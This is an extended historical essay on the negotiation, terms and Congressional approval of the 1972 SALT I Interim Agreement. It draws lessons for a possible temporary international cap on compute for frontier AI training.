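# The 1972 SALT I Interim Agreement as a Model for a Temporary Freeze on Frontier AI Training

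## Why did the superpowers settle for a temporary freeze in 1972?

The Interim Agreement was a five-year deal between the United States and the Soviet Union that limited how many launchers each country could have for its long-range nuclear missiles. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972, along with the ABM Treaty, which restricted defences against ballistic missiles and had no end date. Both accords came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) and are together known as SALT I. When the Department of State (1972) sent the texts to Nixon that June, it called the Interim Agreement "limited in scope and time" and presented it as a way to hold launcher numbers down until negotiators finished a fuller treaty.

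### Missiles, defences and the first strike

The Interim Agreement counted missile launchers, meaning the underground silos that hold intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and the submarine tubes that hold submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). One missile can carry several nuclear explosives, called warheads. If each warhead can strike a different target, they are called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). A country can therefore multiply its warheads without building new launchers.

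Both governments relied on deterrence, the threat to retaliate. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara explained that this required forces strong enough to absorb a Soviet first strike, a surprise attack meant to destroy the other side's weapons before it can use them, and still do unacceptable damage in return. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker uses at least one missile on every silo it destroys and gains little by going first. With MIRVs, one missile can threaten several silos, so an attacker can gain more by going first. According to the OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, a couple of hundred large, accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs could later have wiped out the most accurate American land-based missiles. Around 1970 American officials worried most about the SS-9, a Soviet ICBM with a much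 larger warhead than any American missile carried.

Missile defence made the problem worse. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system fires interceptors at incoming warheads. Even a system too weak to stop a full attack might stop the few missiles that survive a first strike, so a rival can reasonably see it as preparation for a first strike. The rival's cheapest response is to build more missiles. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, called this the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon" in a speech (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). He had already made the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at the Glassboro summit in June 1967, and the National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". Within a few years, Soviet diplomats were the ones pressing for limits on defences.

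### The launcher count

The United States stopped adding missile launchers in 1967. The Soviet Union was far behind at that point and kept building. In his foreign policy report to Congress of February 1972, Nixon gave these figures for launchers in operation (the totals are simple sums):

| | Mid-1965 | End 1969 | End 1970 | End 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ICBMs | 934 | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,054 |
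| Soviet ICBMs | 224 | 1,190 | 1,440 | 1,520 |
| US SLBMs | 464 | 656 | 656 | 656 |
| Soviet SLBMs | 107 | 240 | 350 | 500 |
| US total | 1,398 | 1,710 | 1,710 | 1,710 |
| Soviet total | 331 | 1,430 | 1,790 | 2,020 |

A year earlier, Nixon had told Congress that the Soviet Union had 1,109 ICBMs at the end of 1969, not 1,190. The later figure of 1,190 is probably right, because Nixon also reported that the Soviet ICBM force grew by nearly a quarter in the first year of the talks. Growth from 1,190 to 1,440 is 21 per cent, while growth from 1,109 would be 30 per cent.

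On these figures, the Soviet Union overtook the United States in total launchers during 1970. It had added a little over 200 ICBMs a year in the late 1960s. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, which reprints a State Department history, gives a similar rate of "some 200 annually." The Soviet Union added 250 in 1970 but only 80 in 1971. Nixon had hoped that the slowdown meant restraint, but by February 1972 he had decided it did not, because the Soviets were building nearly 100 new silos and had increased submarine production. Their navy gained 110 launch tubes in 1970 and 150 in 1971. The silos under construction largely explain why the freeze left the Soviet Union with 1,618 ICBM silos and the United States with 1,054, the totals listed in the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

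The Soviet Union had more missile launchers, but the United States was fitting MIRVs to its missiles and led in warheads. The United States also had more long-range bombers, better submarines, and aircraft at bases and on carriers within reach of Soviet territory. Each country could therefore point to a category in which it was behind.

### From one treaty to two agreements

In January 1964, the United States proposed a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of both sides' offensive and defensive nuclear vehicles. The Soviet government refused because the United States was ahead, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*. A freeze preserves the existing ranking, so the country that is behind has good reason to wait. By 1970, however, the Soviet Union had caught up.

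President Lyndon Johnson announced on 1 July 1968 that the United States and the Soviet Union would negotiate on offensive and defensive weapons together. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August ended his plans, and the talks opened under Nixon in Helsinki on 17 November 1969. The two sides soon disagreed over the meaning of "strategic". Soviet negotiators wanted to count American aircraft stationed within range of the Soviet Union, known as forward-based systems, but not their own medium-range missiles. American negotiators rejected this definition.

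The two sides also disagreed about scope. In December 1970 the Soviet government formally proposed an ABM agreement first, with offensive limits to follow later. Some American officials and outside experts liked the idea. They argued that if neither side had defences to overcome, neither would feel much pressure to build more missiles. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, thought the Soviet build-up would continue anyway, including the deployment of SS-9s. Safeguard, the American ABM programme, was planned for up to 12 sites and was on paper far more capable than the Soviet system around Moscow. It was the main thing the United States had to trade, and a deal on defences alone would have used it up before offensive limits were agreed.

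Nixon preferred a single agreement covering everything. This required a formula for equating large missiles with small ones and old submarines with new ones, and nobody had found one that both sides would accept. In his 1972 report, Nixon described the fallback he had reached by the end of 1970: if the technical problems could not be solved, "an interim step might be a freeze at current levels" on the most destabilising offensive weapons.

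Nixon and Kissinger bypassed their own government to propose the freeze. Kissinger had a private channel to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. The Secretary of State, the Secretary of Defense and the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, did not know he was using it to discuss SALT. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger's own note of his meeting with Dobrynin on 9 January 1971, records his offer. The United States would accept an ABM agreement if the Soviet Union would stop starting new land-based missiles until the two sides had a formal agreement on offensive weapons. Kissinger left the question of submarines for later.

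Dobrynin came back two weeks later with questions from Moscow. He asked whether the freeze covered only numbers or quality as well. Kissinger said it covered only numbers because nobody could verify a freeze on quality, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that day. His answer shaped the whole agreement, which let both sides keep improving their missiles, including with MIRVs, as long as they didn't add launchers. Dobrynin also called forward-based aircraft the major problem. Kissinger suggested handling them through a tacit understanding while negotiations continued, which a temporary agreement made much easier.

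The Politburo, the Soviet ruling committee, agreed in principle in February, but little happened for the next two months. *Nixon and Arms Control*, Garrity and Mahan's study of Nixon's secret White House recordings, shows him and Kissinger waiting anxiously while the Soviet leaders prepared for a Party Congress. The two sides still disagreed about sequence. In a note that spring, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Transcript of a Telephone Conversation*, the Soviets accepted the idea of "freezing" offensive weapons but put off the details until after an ABM agreement. Kissinger wanted both agreements finished together, so in mid-May he pressed Dobrynin to put the word "simultaneously" into Kosygin's formal letter. Dobrynin replied that it was implied, and that going back to the Politburo would cause ill will. Nixon grumbled but settled for a written record of the American understanding.

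On 19 May Kissinger gave the news to Smith and to Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, and Nixon himself told the Secretary of State. At noon the next day Nixon read a joint statement on television (*Remarks Announcing an Agreement on Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, 1971). The two governments would concentrate that year on an ABM agreement and, together with concluding it, would "agree on certain measures with respect to the limitation of offensive strategic weapons". That phrase was vague because they had not yet settled which weapons to limit, from what date or for how long. Laird noticed that the private letters used the word "treaty" for defences but only "agreement" for offences, which seemed to him to favour the Soviet side.

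The linkage nearly failed at once. When the formal talks resumed, Soviet negotiators argued that the freeze should wait until the ABM text was complete, and Kissinger told the American ambassador to stall in the Berlin negotiations, which mattered to Moscow. By February 1972 the two sides had converged on a long-term treaty for defences, where comprehensive limits were possible, and a provisional freeze on offences, where they were not yet possible, with a second round of negotiations to follow. The freeze would also include submarines, a question Kissinger had left open.

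### What each side wanted from it

The freeze appealed to the American government because it would stop a Soviet programme and no American one. In Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, Kissinger recalled that the Pentagon was wary of SALT at first but came to support it because Congress was cutting the defence budget and a ceiling on Soviet missiles would keep the gap from widening. Nixon also wanted a summit and credit for an arms agreement before the 1972 election, and the tapes leave little doubt that he cared a great deal about who received that credit.

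Senator Henry Jackson, the agreement's most important critic, objected that it locked in a four-to-one Soviet advantage in missile payload, the weight a side's missiles can carry. Kissinger drafted the administration's answer from the Moscow summit in *Backchannel Message From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*. He argued that the agreement should be compared with having no agreement at all, and that it "stops nothing on our side that we had planned". It would also expire just as a new American missile submarine, Trident, became available to add to the US force.

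Kissinger wrote his talking points to defeat an opponent, so they deserve some suspicion. His claim about American plans holds up well, since the number of American launchers had not changed in five years. His claim about what the Soviet Union would otherwise have built is a forecast, and it is more convincing for submarines than for ICBMs. The Soviet submarine buildup was accelerating, and he thought the limit was about 25 boats below what Soviet yards could have produced, while ICBM additions had already dropped sharply. Yet in January 1971 he had been willing to leave submarines out of the freeze.

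Soviet motives are harder to establish, and Nixon told Congress that "we cannot know the intentions of the Soviet leadership". The negotiating record does show that the Soviets wanted to stop Safeguard. Early in the talks Dobrynin complained to Smith about the programme's expansion. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* of that meeting, Smith recognised a familiar suspicion that the United States was using China as a pretext for a system aimed at the Soviet Union. Cost is a weaker explanation. RAND's *Soviet Interests in SALT* concluded that economic pressure had helped bring the Soviet Union to the table but had never been the main influence on its strategic policy. The freeze also required little of the Soviets, who kept a lead in launchers, could go on modernising, and gave up no position on forward-based aircraft.

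The freeze's short duration made these unequal limits tolerable. Neither government would have accepted the same numbers permanently, the Americans because they were behind in launchers and the Soviets because American bombers and forward-based aircraft were not counted. Nixon told Congress that holding out for an agreement on every offensive system would have meant letting the Soviet build-up continue "perhaps for a considerable period."

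### The same choice for AI

A government that wants to limit the most advanced artificial intelligence faces a version of that choice. A frontier training run trains an AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has yet reached. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A training cap would limit that total for any one model. A full AI treaty would have to settle much more, including which capabilities are dangerous, who may inspect whose data centres and what happens to a country that cheats, and developers would go on training stronger models during the negotiations. The Soviet Union added 590 launchers in the first two years of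 SALT, even though silos and submarines take a long time to build. AI developers release new models within months, so by the time negotiators finish a complete agreement, the systems it was written for may no longer be in use. A cap on training compute could start sooner and stay in place while they work on the rest.

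## What did the agreement freeze, and for how long?

The *Interim Agreement* (1972) has eight short articles and a Protocol on submarines. Together they stopped both sides from starting new ICBM silos and capped their submarine launchers, but placed few limits on the missiles themselves. The negotiators added agreed statements to explain particular terms, and each delegation made unilateral statements on points the other would not accept.

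### Silos on land

Article I barred both sides from starting to build new fixed land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. Each side could finish the launchers under active construction when Nixon and Brezhnev signed on 26 May. According to the State Department, neither side could resume work on silos where construction had stopped earlier. The ban also prevented either side from moving a silo, because that would mean building a new one.

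The limit on land-based launchers applied only to "fixed" ones, which left out missiles carried on vehicles. Neither side had deployed any, and the two governments left that question for the next round of talks. Test and training launchers were also exempt, although both sides agreed not to increase their number significantly.

The agreement banned starting new ICBM launchers after a cut-off date, so each side's limit was whatever it had built or begun by then. The text contains no ICBM totals. The figures of 1,054 American and about 1,618 Soviet launchers come from official American statements, including the State Department's letter to Nixon in June 1972. The Soviet figure, which included silos still under construction, was an American estimate. The agreement did not require the Soviet Union to confirm it, so the United States had to police the Soviet limit using its own estimate.

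Article II limited the largest missiles by prohibiting both sides from converting launchers for light ICBMs, or for ICBMs of types deployed before 1964, into launchers for heavy ICBMs of later types. The State Department classed the American Minuteman and the Soviet SS-11 and SS-13 as light. The American Titan and the Soviet SS-7 and SS-8 were the older types. The SS-9 was the only modern heavy missile in service. Because the agreement also banned new silos, the Soviet Union could keep the SS-9 launchers it had or was building but could not add any, and the United States, which had no modern heavy missiles, could not acquire them. The two governments never agreed on how big a light missile could become before it counted as heavy.

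The two sides did agree on silo size, in a statement that silo dimensions would not be significantly increased during modernisation. The two chief negotiators recorded that "significantly" meant more than 10 to 15 per cent. Soviet officials resisted the number until the last day. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* for 25 May, Leonid Smirnov, a deputy chairman of the Soviet Council of Ministers, asked Kissinger what would be done about an increase of 15½ per cent. Kissinger replied that the Americans had not insisted on a limit on volume. That was a real concession, because making a silo 15 per cent wider and 15 per cent deeper increases its volume by about 52 per cent.

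### Submarines and the replacement rule

The Soviet government had at first resisted including submarines, and Nixon was willing to make a concession on missile defence to get them included. The State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 158* contains his March 1972 instructions to the American delegation. If the Soviets agreed to limit SLBM launchers, the delegation could offer each side two ABM sites and a total of 200 interceptors, which would let the Soviet Union defend an ICBM field as well as Moscow. The ABM Treaty set the same limits.

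Article III limited SLBM launchers and modern missile submarines to the numbers operational and under construction on the day of signature, but let each side add more if it retired an equal number of older launchers. The Protocol set a baseline for each side, above which it had to start retiring old launchers, and a ceiling it could not exceed. In the table, the figures for retirements, for ICBMs after replacement and for all launchers are simple arithmetic and assume that each side retires only ICBM launchers.

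| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| SLBM baseline | 656 | 740 |
| SLBM ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| Older launchers to retire to reach the ceiling | 54 | 210 |
| Ceiling on modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |
| ICBM launchers at signature | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| ICBM launchers after full replacement | 1,000 | about 1,408 |
| All launchers, before and after replacement | 1,710 | about 2,358 |

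The United States could retire its 54 Titan launchers and add 54 submarine tubes. Its ICBM force would fall from 1,054 to 1,000, its submarine tubes would rise from 656 to 710, and its total would stay at 1,710. The Soviet Union could add 210 tubes in the same way. Each side could therefore move part of its force from old silos to new submarines, which are much harder to find and destroy, without adding to its total.

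The Soviet Union had to begin retiring old launchers when its 741st launcher on a nuclear-powered submarine began sea trials. The agreed statement on dismantling required each side to start by then and to finish within "the shortest possible agreed period of time". In *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*, written a few days before the signing, Smith expected a firmer rule that the old launchers be gone by the time the new submarine entered service. The final wording left the timetable to the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body that the ABM Treaty set up.

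### Where the number 740 came from

The American baseline of 656 was a count of the launch tubes on 41 submarines, while the Soviet baseline was a bargaining figure. Smith (1972), in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*, explained to Kissinger how American officials had arrived at it. The CIA thought the Soviet Union had 41 to 43 modern submarines, which Americans called the Y class, in service or under construction, with 608 to 652 launchers. Another 100 launchers on the older G and H classes brought the total to between 708 and 752.

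Smith called 740 "a relatively safe arbitrary figure" near the top of that range. The Americans had also worked backwards from the ceiling of 950 to a baseline that would oblige the Soviets to scrap all of their old SS-7 and SS-8 missiles to reach the ceiling. They were confident that the Soviet Union had 209 launchers for those missiles, and subtracting 209 from 950 gave 741, which they rounded to 740. The rounding also explains why the rule called for 210 retirements when the Soviets had only 209 old ICBM launchers.

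In Moscow the Soviets argued for a higher baseline. Smirnov said they had 48 modern submarines with 16 launchers each, for a total of 768. That baseline would have reduced the required retirements from 210 to 182. Kissinger told him the Americans did not believe the Soviet Union had 48 such submarines. He offered to accept 740, or perhaps 768, if the figure also covered the old G and H classes, because he needed to tell Congress that every additional Soviet submarine replaced something.

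Smirnov agreed to count the nuclear-powered H class but not the diesel-powered G class. Officials in Washington, including the Secretary of Defense and the director of the CIA, had just cabled that a limit of 950 on launchers of every type, including those on G-class boats, was essential. They recommended delaying the agreement if the Soviets refused. Kissinger instead proposed a compromise that became the last rule in the Protocol. The old missiles on G-class boats would not count, but modern missiles on any Soviet submarine would.

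The compromise made the baseline more generous than it had looked. Kissinger put the number of G-class launchers at 70. Without them, the American estimate of Soviet launchers on nuclear-powered submarines drops to between 638 and 682. If that estimate was right, the freeze let the Soviet Union add between 58 and 102 launchers, or roughly four to six submarines' worth, before the replacement rule required it to retire anything.

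The 740 included about 30 old launchers on H-class boats, so the Soviets would have had to retire 240 launchers to have a fleet of 950 entirely modern ones. They could instead keep the old boats and stop at 920 modern launchers. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that they kept the boats.

The American right to three extra submarines seems to have been largely nominal. In Moscow, Smirnov described the American allowance as 41 submarines "plus three you would not use", and Kissinger did not correct him. The gap between 62 Soviet submarines and 44 American ones was awkward for the administration in Congress. Kissinger told the Soviets that their extra submarines compensated them for geography, while Smirnov complained that his navy considered the Soviet figures extremely small, given American bases abroad.

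The agreement did not mention British and French missile submarines. Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, tried to bring them in with a unilateral statement on 17 May. He said the Soviet Union accepted the United States and its NATO allies together having up to 50 modern submarines with up to 800 launchers. If the allies expanded beyond the submarines they already had or were building, the Soviet Union would claim the right to build more as well. Smith rejected this reasoning on 24 May, and both men repeated their positions on the day of signature. The two governments signed the agreement while openly disagreeing about whether an allied buildup would entitle the Soviet Union to exceed its limit. A similar dispute would come up under an American-Chinese cap on AI training if a developer in another country approached the frontier.

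### What each side could still improve

Article IV allowed both sides to modernise and replace their missiles and launchers, as long as they respected the other articles. The State Department told Nixon this meant the United States could adapt its existing silos for the Minuteman III missile and submarine tubes for the Poseidon missile, and could build new submarines to replace old ones. Both missiles carried MIRVs, so the United States could keep adding warheads.

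The Soviet Union had the same freedom, within the limits on heavy missiles and silo size. Neither side accepted any limit on its number of warheads or bombers, or on the accuracy of its missiles. Apart from Article II and the silo rule, the freeze covered numbers only, as Kissinger had told Dobrynin it would.

### Five years, unless replaced earlier

The introduction to one published text of the *Interim Agreement* calls it "a holding action". Article VIII gave the agreement a term of five years "unless replaced earlier by an agreement on more complete measures". It entered into force on 3 October 1972, so it would lapse in October 1977 at the latest.

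Nixon had told the delegation in March that five years was the shortest term he would accept. He was open to different arrangements for what came afterwards, including automatic renewal and extension by mutual agreement, but the final text contained neither. If the negotiators had no new treaty by the end of the fifth year, the limits would expire, and the two governments would have to improvise to keep them.

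Article VII of the agreement obliged both sides "to continue active negotiations" on strategic offensive arms, and Article VIII added the aim of concluding a fuller agreement as soon as possible. This duty was weak because it set no agenda and no date for a first draft, and a government could meet it by attending every session and conceding nothing. Only the five-year limit put real pressure on the two governments, and that pressure was equal only if both feared the end of the freeze equally.

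Article VII also provided that the freeze would not prejudice the scope or terms of a later agreement. The Soviet Union still wanted the next treaty to deal with American submarine bases abroad, as Semenov said in his statement of 17 May. The United States had accepted lower launcher ceilings than the Soviet Union and did not want to start the next negotiation from them. The clause let both governments treat the 1972 numbers as a stopgap, but it also left the postponed arguments unsettled, so the negotiators of the fuller treaty would have to take up almost all of them again.

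Either side could leave early on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the agreement had jeopardised its supreme interests. It had to tell the other side what those events were. The government that wanted to leave was the sole judge of whether they were serious enough, so the clause gave the other side time and an explanation but could not prevent a withdrawal. The ABM Treaty had the same clause.

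### The months before it took effect

The Interim Agreement could enter into force only when the two governments exchanged written notices of acceptance, which they had to do when they exchanged ratifications of the ABM Treaty. Neither side could therefore secure the limits it wanted most while delaying the others. The Soviet Union could not get a binding limit on American missile defences without accepting the freeze on its own launchers.

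The agreement did not enter into force until the two governments exchanged notices of acceptance on 3 October 1972, 130 days after signing it. Congress had authorised approval only on 30 September. A government that expected a freeze could have used those months to start as many silos as possible.

Before the summit, the delegations had agreed how to act between signature and entry into force. On 6 May Semenov said that the Soviet Union was prepared to observe both agreements from the date of signature. The Americans accepted on 20 May and said they took this to mean that, until the agreements took effect, neither side would do anything they would prohibit once in force. This standstill would last unless one side gave notice that it did not intend to go ahead with ratification or approval. The Soviet delegation agreed.

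The dates were not fully consistent. Nixon had authorised the delegation to propose that the silo freeze begin on signature, but Article I set the start at 1 July, five weeks later. Read literally, the standstill did not forbid starting a silo in June, because Article I would not have forbidden it either. But the agreed statement on unfinished silos protected only those under active construction on 26 May, so there was no clear right to complete a silo begun in June. The State Department treated 26 May as the date that mattered.

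A cap on AI training would need a standstill even more than the 1972 freeze did. A developer can prepare a large training run in private and start it quickly once the chips are in place, so a few months' warning of a cap could be enough time to begin the run the negotiators meant to prevent.

### The link to the ABM Treaty

The two accords took effect together, but only the freeze had an expiry date. If it expired without a replacement, the Soviet Union could resume building missiles that threatened American silos, while the United States would still face strict limits on defending those silos.

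Nixon wanted protection against this. His delegation had proposed a special clause in the ABM Treaty that would allow withdrawal if the follow-on negotiations failed, and in March he told the delegation to set the period at five years. He was willing to drop the clause if the delegation could put the same point on the record another way, which Smith did in a formal statement on 9 May 1972.

Smith said the next round of talks should aim to reduce the threats to each side's retaliatory forces on a long-term basis. He said that if the two governments reached no more complete agreement on offensive arms within five years, American supreme interests "could be jeopardized", and this "would constitute a basis for withdrawal from the ABM Treaty". He added that the administration would inform Congress of this position, and the State Department reproduced his statement in full in its letter to Nixon.

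Smith's wording followed the treaty's withdrawal clause, which already allowed the United States to leave if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Smith warned that it might treat a failed negotiation as such an event. The Soviet delegation did not endorse his statement, and the word "could" left a future president free to ignore it. Nixon had first wanted a much stronger clause, under which both sides would have accepted the failure of the talks as a ground for withdrawal.

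Still, the threat was aimed at the limits on American defences, which the Soviet government valued. The timing also helped a little, because the ABM Treaty called for a joint review every five years and the first would fall due in October 1977, just as the freeze expired. But the United States could carry out the threat only by giving up the limits on Soviet defences as well. A president who disliked the state of the offensive talks in 1977 would have to decide whether to give up the ABM Treaty in addition to losing the freeze.

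## How was it approved without a two-thirds Senate vote?

Nixon asked both houses of Congress to approve the Interim Agreement by joint resolution, a form of legislation that needs a simple majority in each house and the president's signature. He sent the ABM Treaty to the Senate alone, where it needed a two-thirds vote.

### Three ways to make an agreement

The Constitution's treaty clause, reprinted in FindLaw's *Treaty Power Under the Constitution*, lets the president make treaties if two-thirds of the senators present agree. When all 100 senators vote, 34 can defeat a treaty. The House of Representatives does not vote on treaties.

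A president's other binding agreements with foreign governments are called executive agreements. Congress can authorise one by passing a law with ordinary majorities in both houses, or the president can conclude one on his own constitutional authority, a power that Widener Law (2012) traces to Supreme Court precedents. In the second case, Congress may learn of the agreement only afterwards. The Case Act of 1972 requires presidents to submit executive agreements to Congress within sixty days of their taking effect, according to a U.S. Senate hearing record from the mid-1970s.

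Section 33 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 prevented Nixon from freezing missiles on his own authority. It barred any action that would commit the country to disarm, or to reduce or limit its forces or weapons, except under the treaty power or with "further affirmative legislation" from Congress. The Justice Department's *Implementation of Standstill Agreement Pending Approval of ABM Treaty* (1972) explains that Congress wanted to stop presidents from making arms agreements alone. The freeze limited American launchers, so Nixon needed either a treaty or a law.

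In the State Department letter of 10 June, Secretary of State William Rogers recommended that Congress approve the agreement by law because it was limited and temporary. He did not mention section 33. Nixon also made the vote sound voluntary. In *Remarks on Signing a Joint Resolution Approving the Interim Agreement* (1972), he called the process "a cooperative venture" and said he had wanted Congress to reach its own conclusion. He may well have wanted that, but section 33 would have required a vote on either a treaty or a law anyway.

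### The months on presidential authority

Until Congress acted, the limits rested on the standstill, each government's promise to behave as if the accords were already in force. This looked much like the presidential commitments section 33 was meant to prevent. Nixon's counsel asked the Justice Department about it, and on 12 June Ralph Erickson, who headed its Office of Legal Counsel, replied that the standstill was lawful, though he admitted that "a technical argument to the contrary could be made".

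Erickson's first reason was that Nixon was asking Congress for approval, so he was not acting alone. He added that, under international law, a country that has signed an agreement is already expected not to undermine it before ratification. He also noted that section 33 allows limits made "pursuant to" the treaty power, and he took this to include temporary steps that a president takes on the way to a treaty. This last argument is too broad, since a president could use it to justify almost any arms limit by promising that a treaty would follow. The first argument is better, but it works only while a vote is coming. That problem returned in 1977, when the limits outlasted the resolution that had authorised them.

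Erickson also considered whether Nixon could stop projects that Congress had already funded. Laird had just suspended work on a Safeguard site at Malmstrom, Montana, which the ABM Treaty would prohibit. Erickson found no obstacle, because defence contracts normally let the government cancel when it chooses and most spending laws permit spending without requiring it. Even if Congress had required the spending, he thought the president could probably withhold the money on defence and foreign policy grounds. His precedents included President Harry Truman's refusal in 1949 to spend $614 million that Congress had voted for extra Air Force groups.

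These powers worked because the government was the customer. A president who signed a cap on AI training could not stop most training runs by cancelling federal contracts, because private developers pay for them with their own money. Even a short standstill might therefore need new legislation to be enforceable. Section 33 may not apply, since it concerns armed forces and armaments. The current version, in the U.S. Code under *Policy formulation*, is narrower still and covers only reductions or limits made "in a militarily significant manner".

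### From signature to entry into force

The table shows how the two accords moved through Congress. The votes come from the Congressional Record (1972), the official transcript of debates; Voteview, a database of roll calls; and the U.S. Senate's *Cloture Motions*, a list of attempts to end debate. The date of entry into force comes from the National Academies' *SALT I Interim Agreement*.

| Date in 1972 | Step | Vote | Days after signature | Source |
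|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Nixon and Brezhnev sign both accords | | 0 | National Academies |
| 3 August | Senate approves the ABM Treaty | 88–2 | 69 | Congressional Record |
| 18 August | House passes the joint resolution | 330–7 | 84 | Voteview |
| 14 September | Senate votes to end debate on the resolution | 76–15 | 111 | U.S. Senate |
| 14 September | Senate adopts Jackson's amendment | 56–35 | 111 | Voteview |
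| 14 September | Senate passes the amended resolution | 88–2 | 111 | Voteview |
| 25 September | House accepts the Senate's version | 308–4 | 122 | Voteview |
| 30 September | Nixon signs Public Law 92-448 | | 127 | Nixon |
| 3 October | Both accords enter into force | | 130 | National Academies |

Approval was much simpler on the Soviet side, where the Politburo controlled policy and there was no legislature that might amend the agreement. Nixon's (1972) *Letter to Chairman Nikolai V. Podgorny of the Soviet Union* is the American notice of acceptance, a single sentence dated 2 October. Podgorny was chairman of the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet, the formal head of state. The two governments exchanged notices the next day.

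### The argument over unequal ceilings

Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, attacked the accords in May. According to a State Department summary of his statement, he predicted they would lead to "an accelerated technological arms race". The United States had more warheads, but the Soviet Union had larger missiles and was free to put more warheads on them. He also complained that the Soviets could keep building submarines until they passed the American total.

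By September he had sharpened the argument. He told the Senate that the agreement guaranteed the Soviet lead in numbers but could not guarantee the American lead in technology, and that the Soviets had always caught up when they thought a technology was important. Ernest Hollings, a Democrat from South Carolina, applied the same reasoning to bombers and to American aircraft based in Europe. The agreement covered neither, so the Soviet Union could build until it matched them, while the United States could not build more silos in response.

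The administration answered by counting the American bombers, MIRVs and forward bases that the freeze left out. Defenders of the agreement also discounted the larger Soviet submarine fleet. They said that the Soviets needed three submarines for every two American ones to keep the same number on patrol, because their ports were farther away. Hollings disagreed, saying that supply ships could serve the submarines at sea, just as they served the Soviet fishing fleet he could see off Charleston.

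The administration also repeated Kissinger's comparison of the freeze with having no agreement. John Pastore, a Democrat from Rhode Island, recalled White House officials saying that without the agreement the Soviet Union could have 99 or 100 missile submarines within five years, compared with a limit of 62 under the freeze. Kissinger's estimate from Moscow had implied about 87. Peter Dominick, a Republican from Colorado, thought that without the agreement the Soviets might have doubled their force of about 313 SS-9s by 1977.

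An analysis published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) says this defence "purposely ignores" how the balance had changed since the talks began. Ignoring that change was fair when deciding whether to accept the deal, since rejecting it would not have removed any missiles already in place. But the defence depended on forecasts that senators could not test.

The administration could also defend the freeze by pointing to its short term. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979), a hostile review of the promises made in 1972, includes Laird's testimony that the United States would still have an adequate deterrent after five years if Congress funded the weapons he had asked for. He named the Trident submarine, the B-1 bomber and a system to defend missile sites. Paul Nitze, a member of the SALT delegation, said the next negotiation might reduce the large Soviet missiles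 that threatened American silos.

This defence supported much of Jackson's case, since limits that were tolerable because they were temporary would be a poor basis for a permanent treaty. Sam Ervin, a Democrat from North Carolina, said every negotiator who testified to the Armed Services Committee had agreed that the United States should not accept similar limits permanently. Jackson asked Congress to write that position into the resolution.

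### What the amendment asked for

Jackson's amendment had 44 sponsors, including him. Part of it restated Smith's May warning about a failure to reach a fuller agreement within five years. The more important part asked that in any later treaty the American ceilings be no lower than the Soviet ones for intercontinental strategic forces. By these Jackson meant land-based missiles, submarine missiles and long-range bombers, in whatever mix each side chose.

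The main dispute was over the word "intercontinental". Edmund Muskie, a Democrat from Maine, wanted the Senate to call for "overall equality" instead. One version of his proposal listed factors to weigh, including launchers, warheads, accuracy, payload, reliability, geography, and the ability to survive an attack. A country could be behind on one measure if it was ahead on others. Jackson replied that nobody could verify some of these things or write a limit on "survivability". He also thought that "overall equality" would let the Soviets count American aircraft in Europe, and even allied forces, to justify having more missiles. The Soviets had sought this since the talks began.

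Muskie replied to Jackson that if the amendment had been American policy during SALT I, "we would have no agreement today." He was probably right, since the agreement depended on leaving out bombers and the forward-based aircraft in Europe, and on letting the Soviet Union have more missiles. Jackson's rule would count the bombers but not the forward-based aircraft, and both choices favored the United States. That was a reasonable opening position, but as a minimum requirement it left the negotiators little to trade.

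The White House supported the amendment without accepting Jackson's reading of it. Nixon's press secretary, Ron Ziegler, said that it was consistent with American policy but that the sponsors' interpretations were their own. Pastore's explanation for the White House's position was that officials knew they had "picked up the short end of the stick" and did not want to admit it in public. Charles Percy, an Illinois Republican who preferred "overall equality", decided the text was vague enough to support.

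The House had passed its resolution without the amendment, and Muskie hoped that negotiators from the two houses would drop it. Nixon seems to have worked to keep it. According to the Nixon Presidential Materials Staff's *Tape Subject Log*, he spoke with Jackson for nine minutes on 18 September about topics including the House, its Foreign Affairs Committee and "possible administration actions". A minute later he was discussing the amendment with William Timmons, his liaison with Congress. The House accepted the Senate's version a week later.

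That version also included other senators' additions. *Public Law 92-448* (1972) begins by endorsing parts of a declaration Nixon and Brezhnev had signed in Moscow, including their promise to avoid military confrontations. Edward Brooke, a Massachusetts Republican, had added a statement that neither country should seek an advantage by developing a first-strike capability. Alan Cranston and Robert Taft had added a call for talks on reducing arms. None of these additions was nearly as contested as Jackson's.

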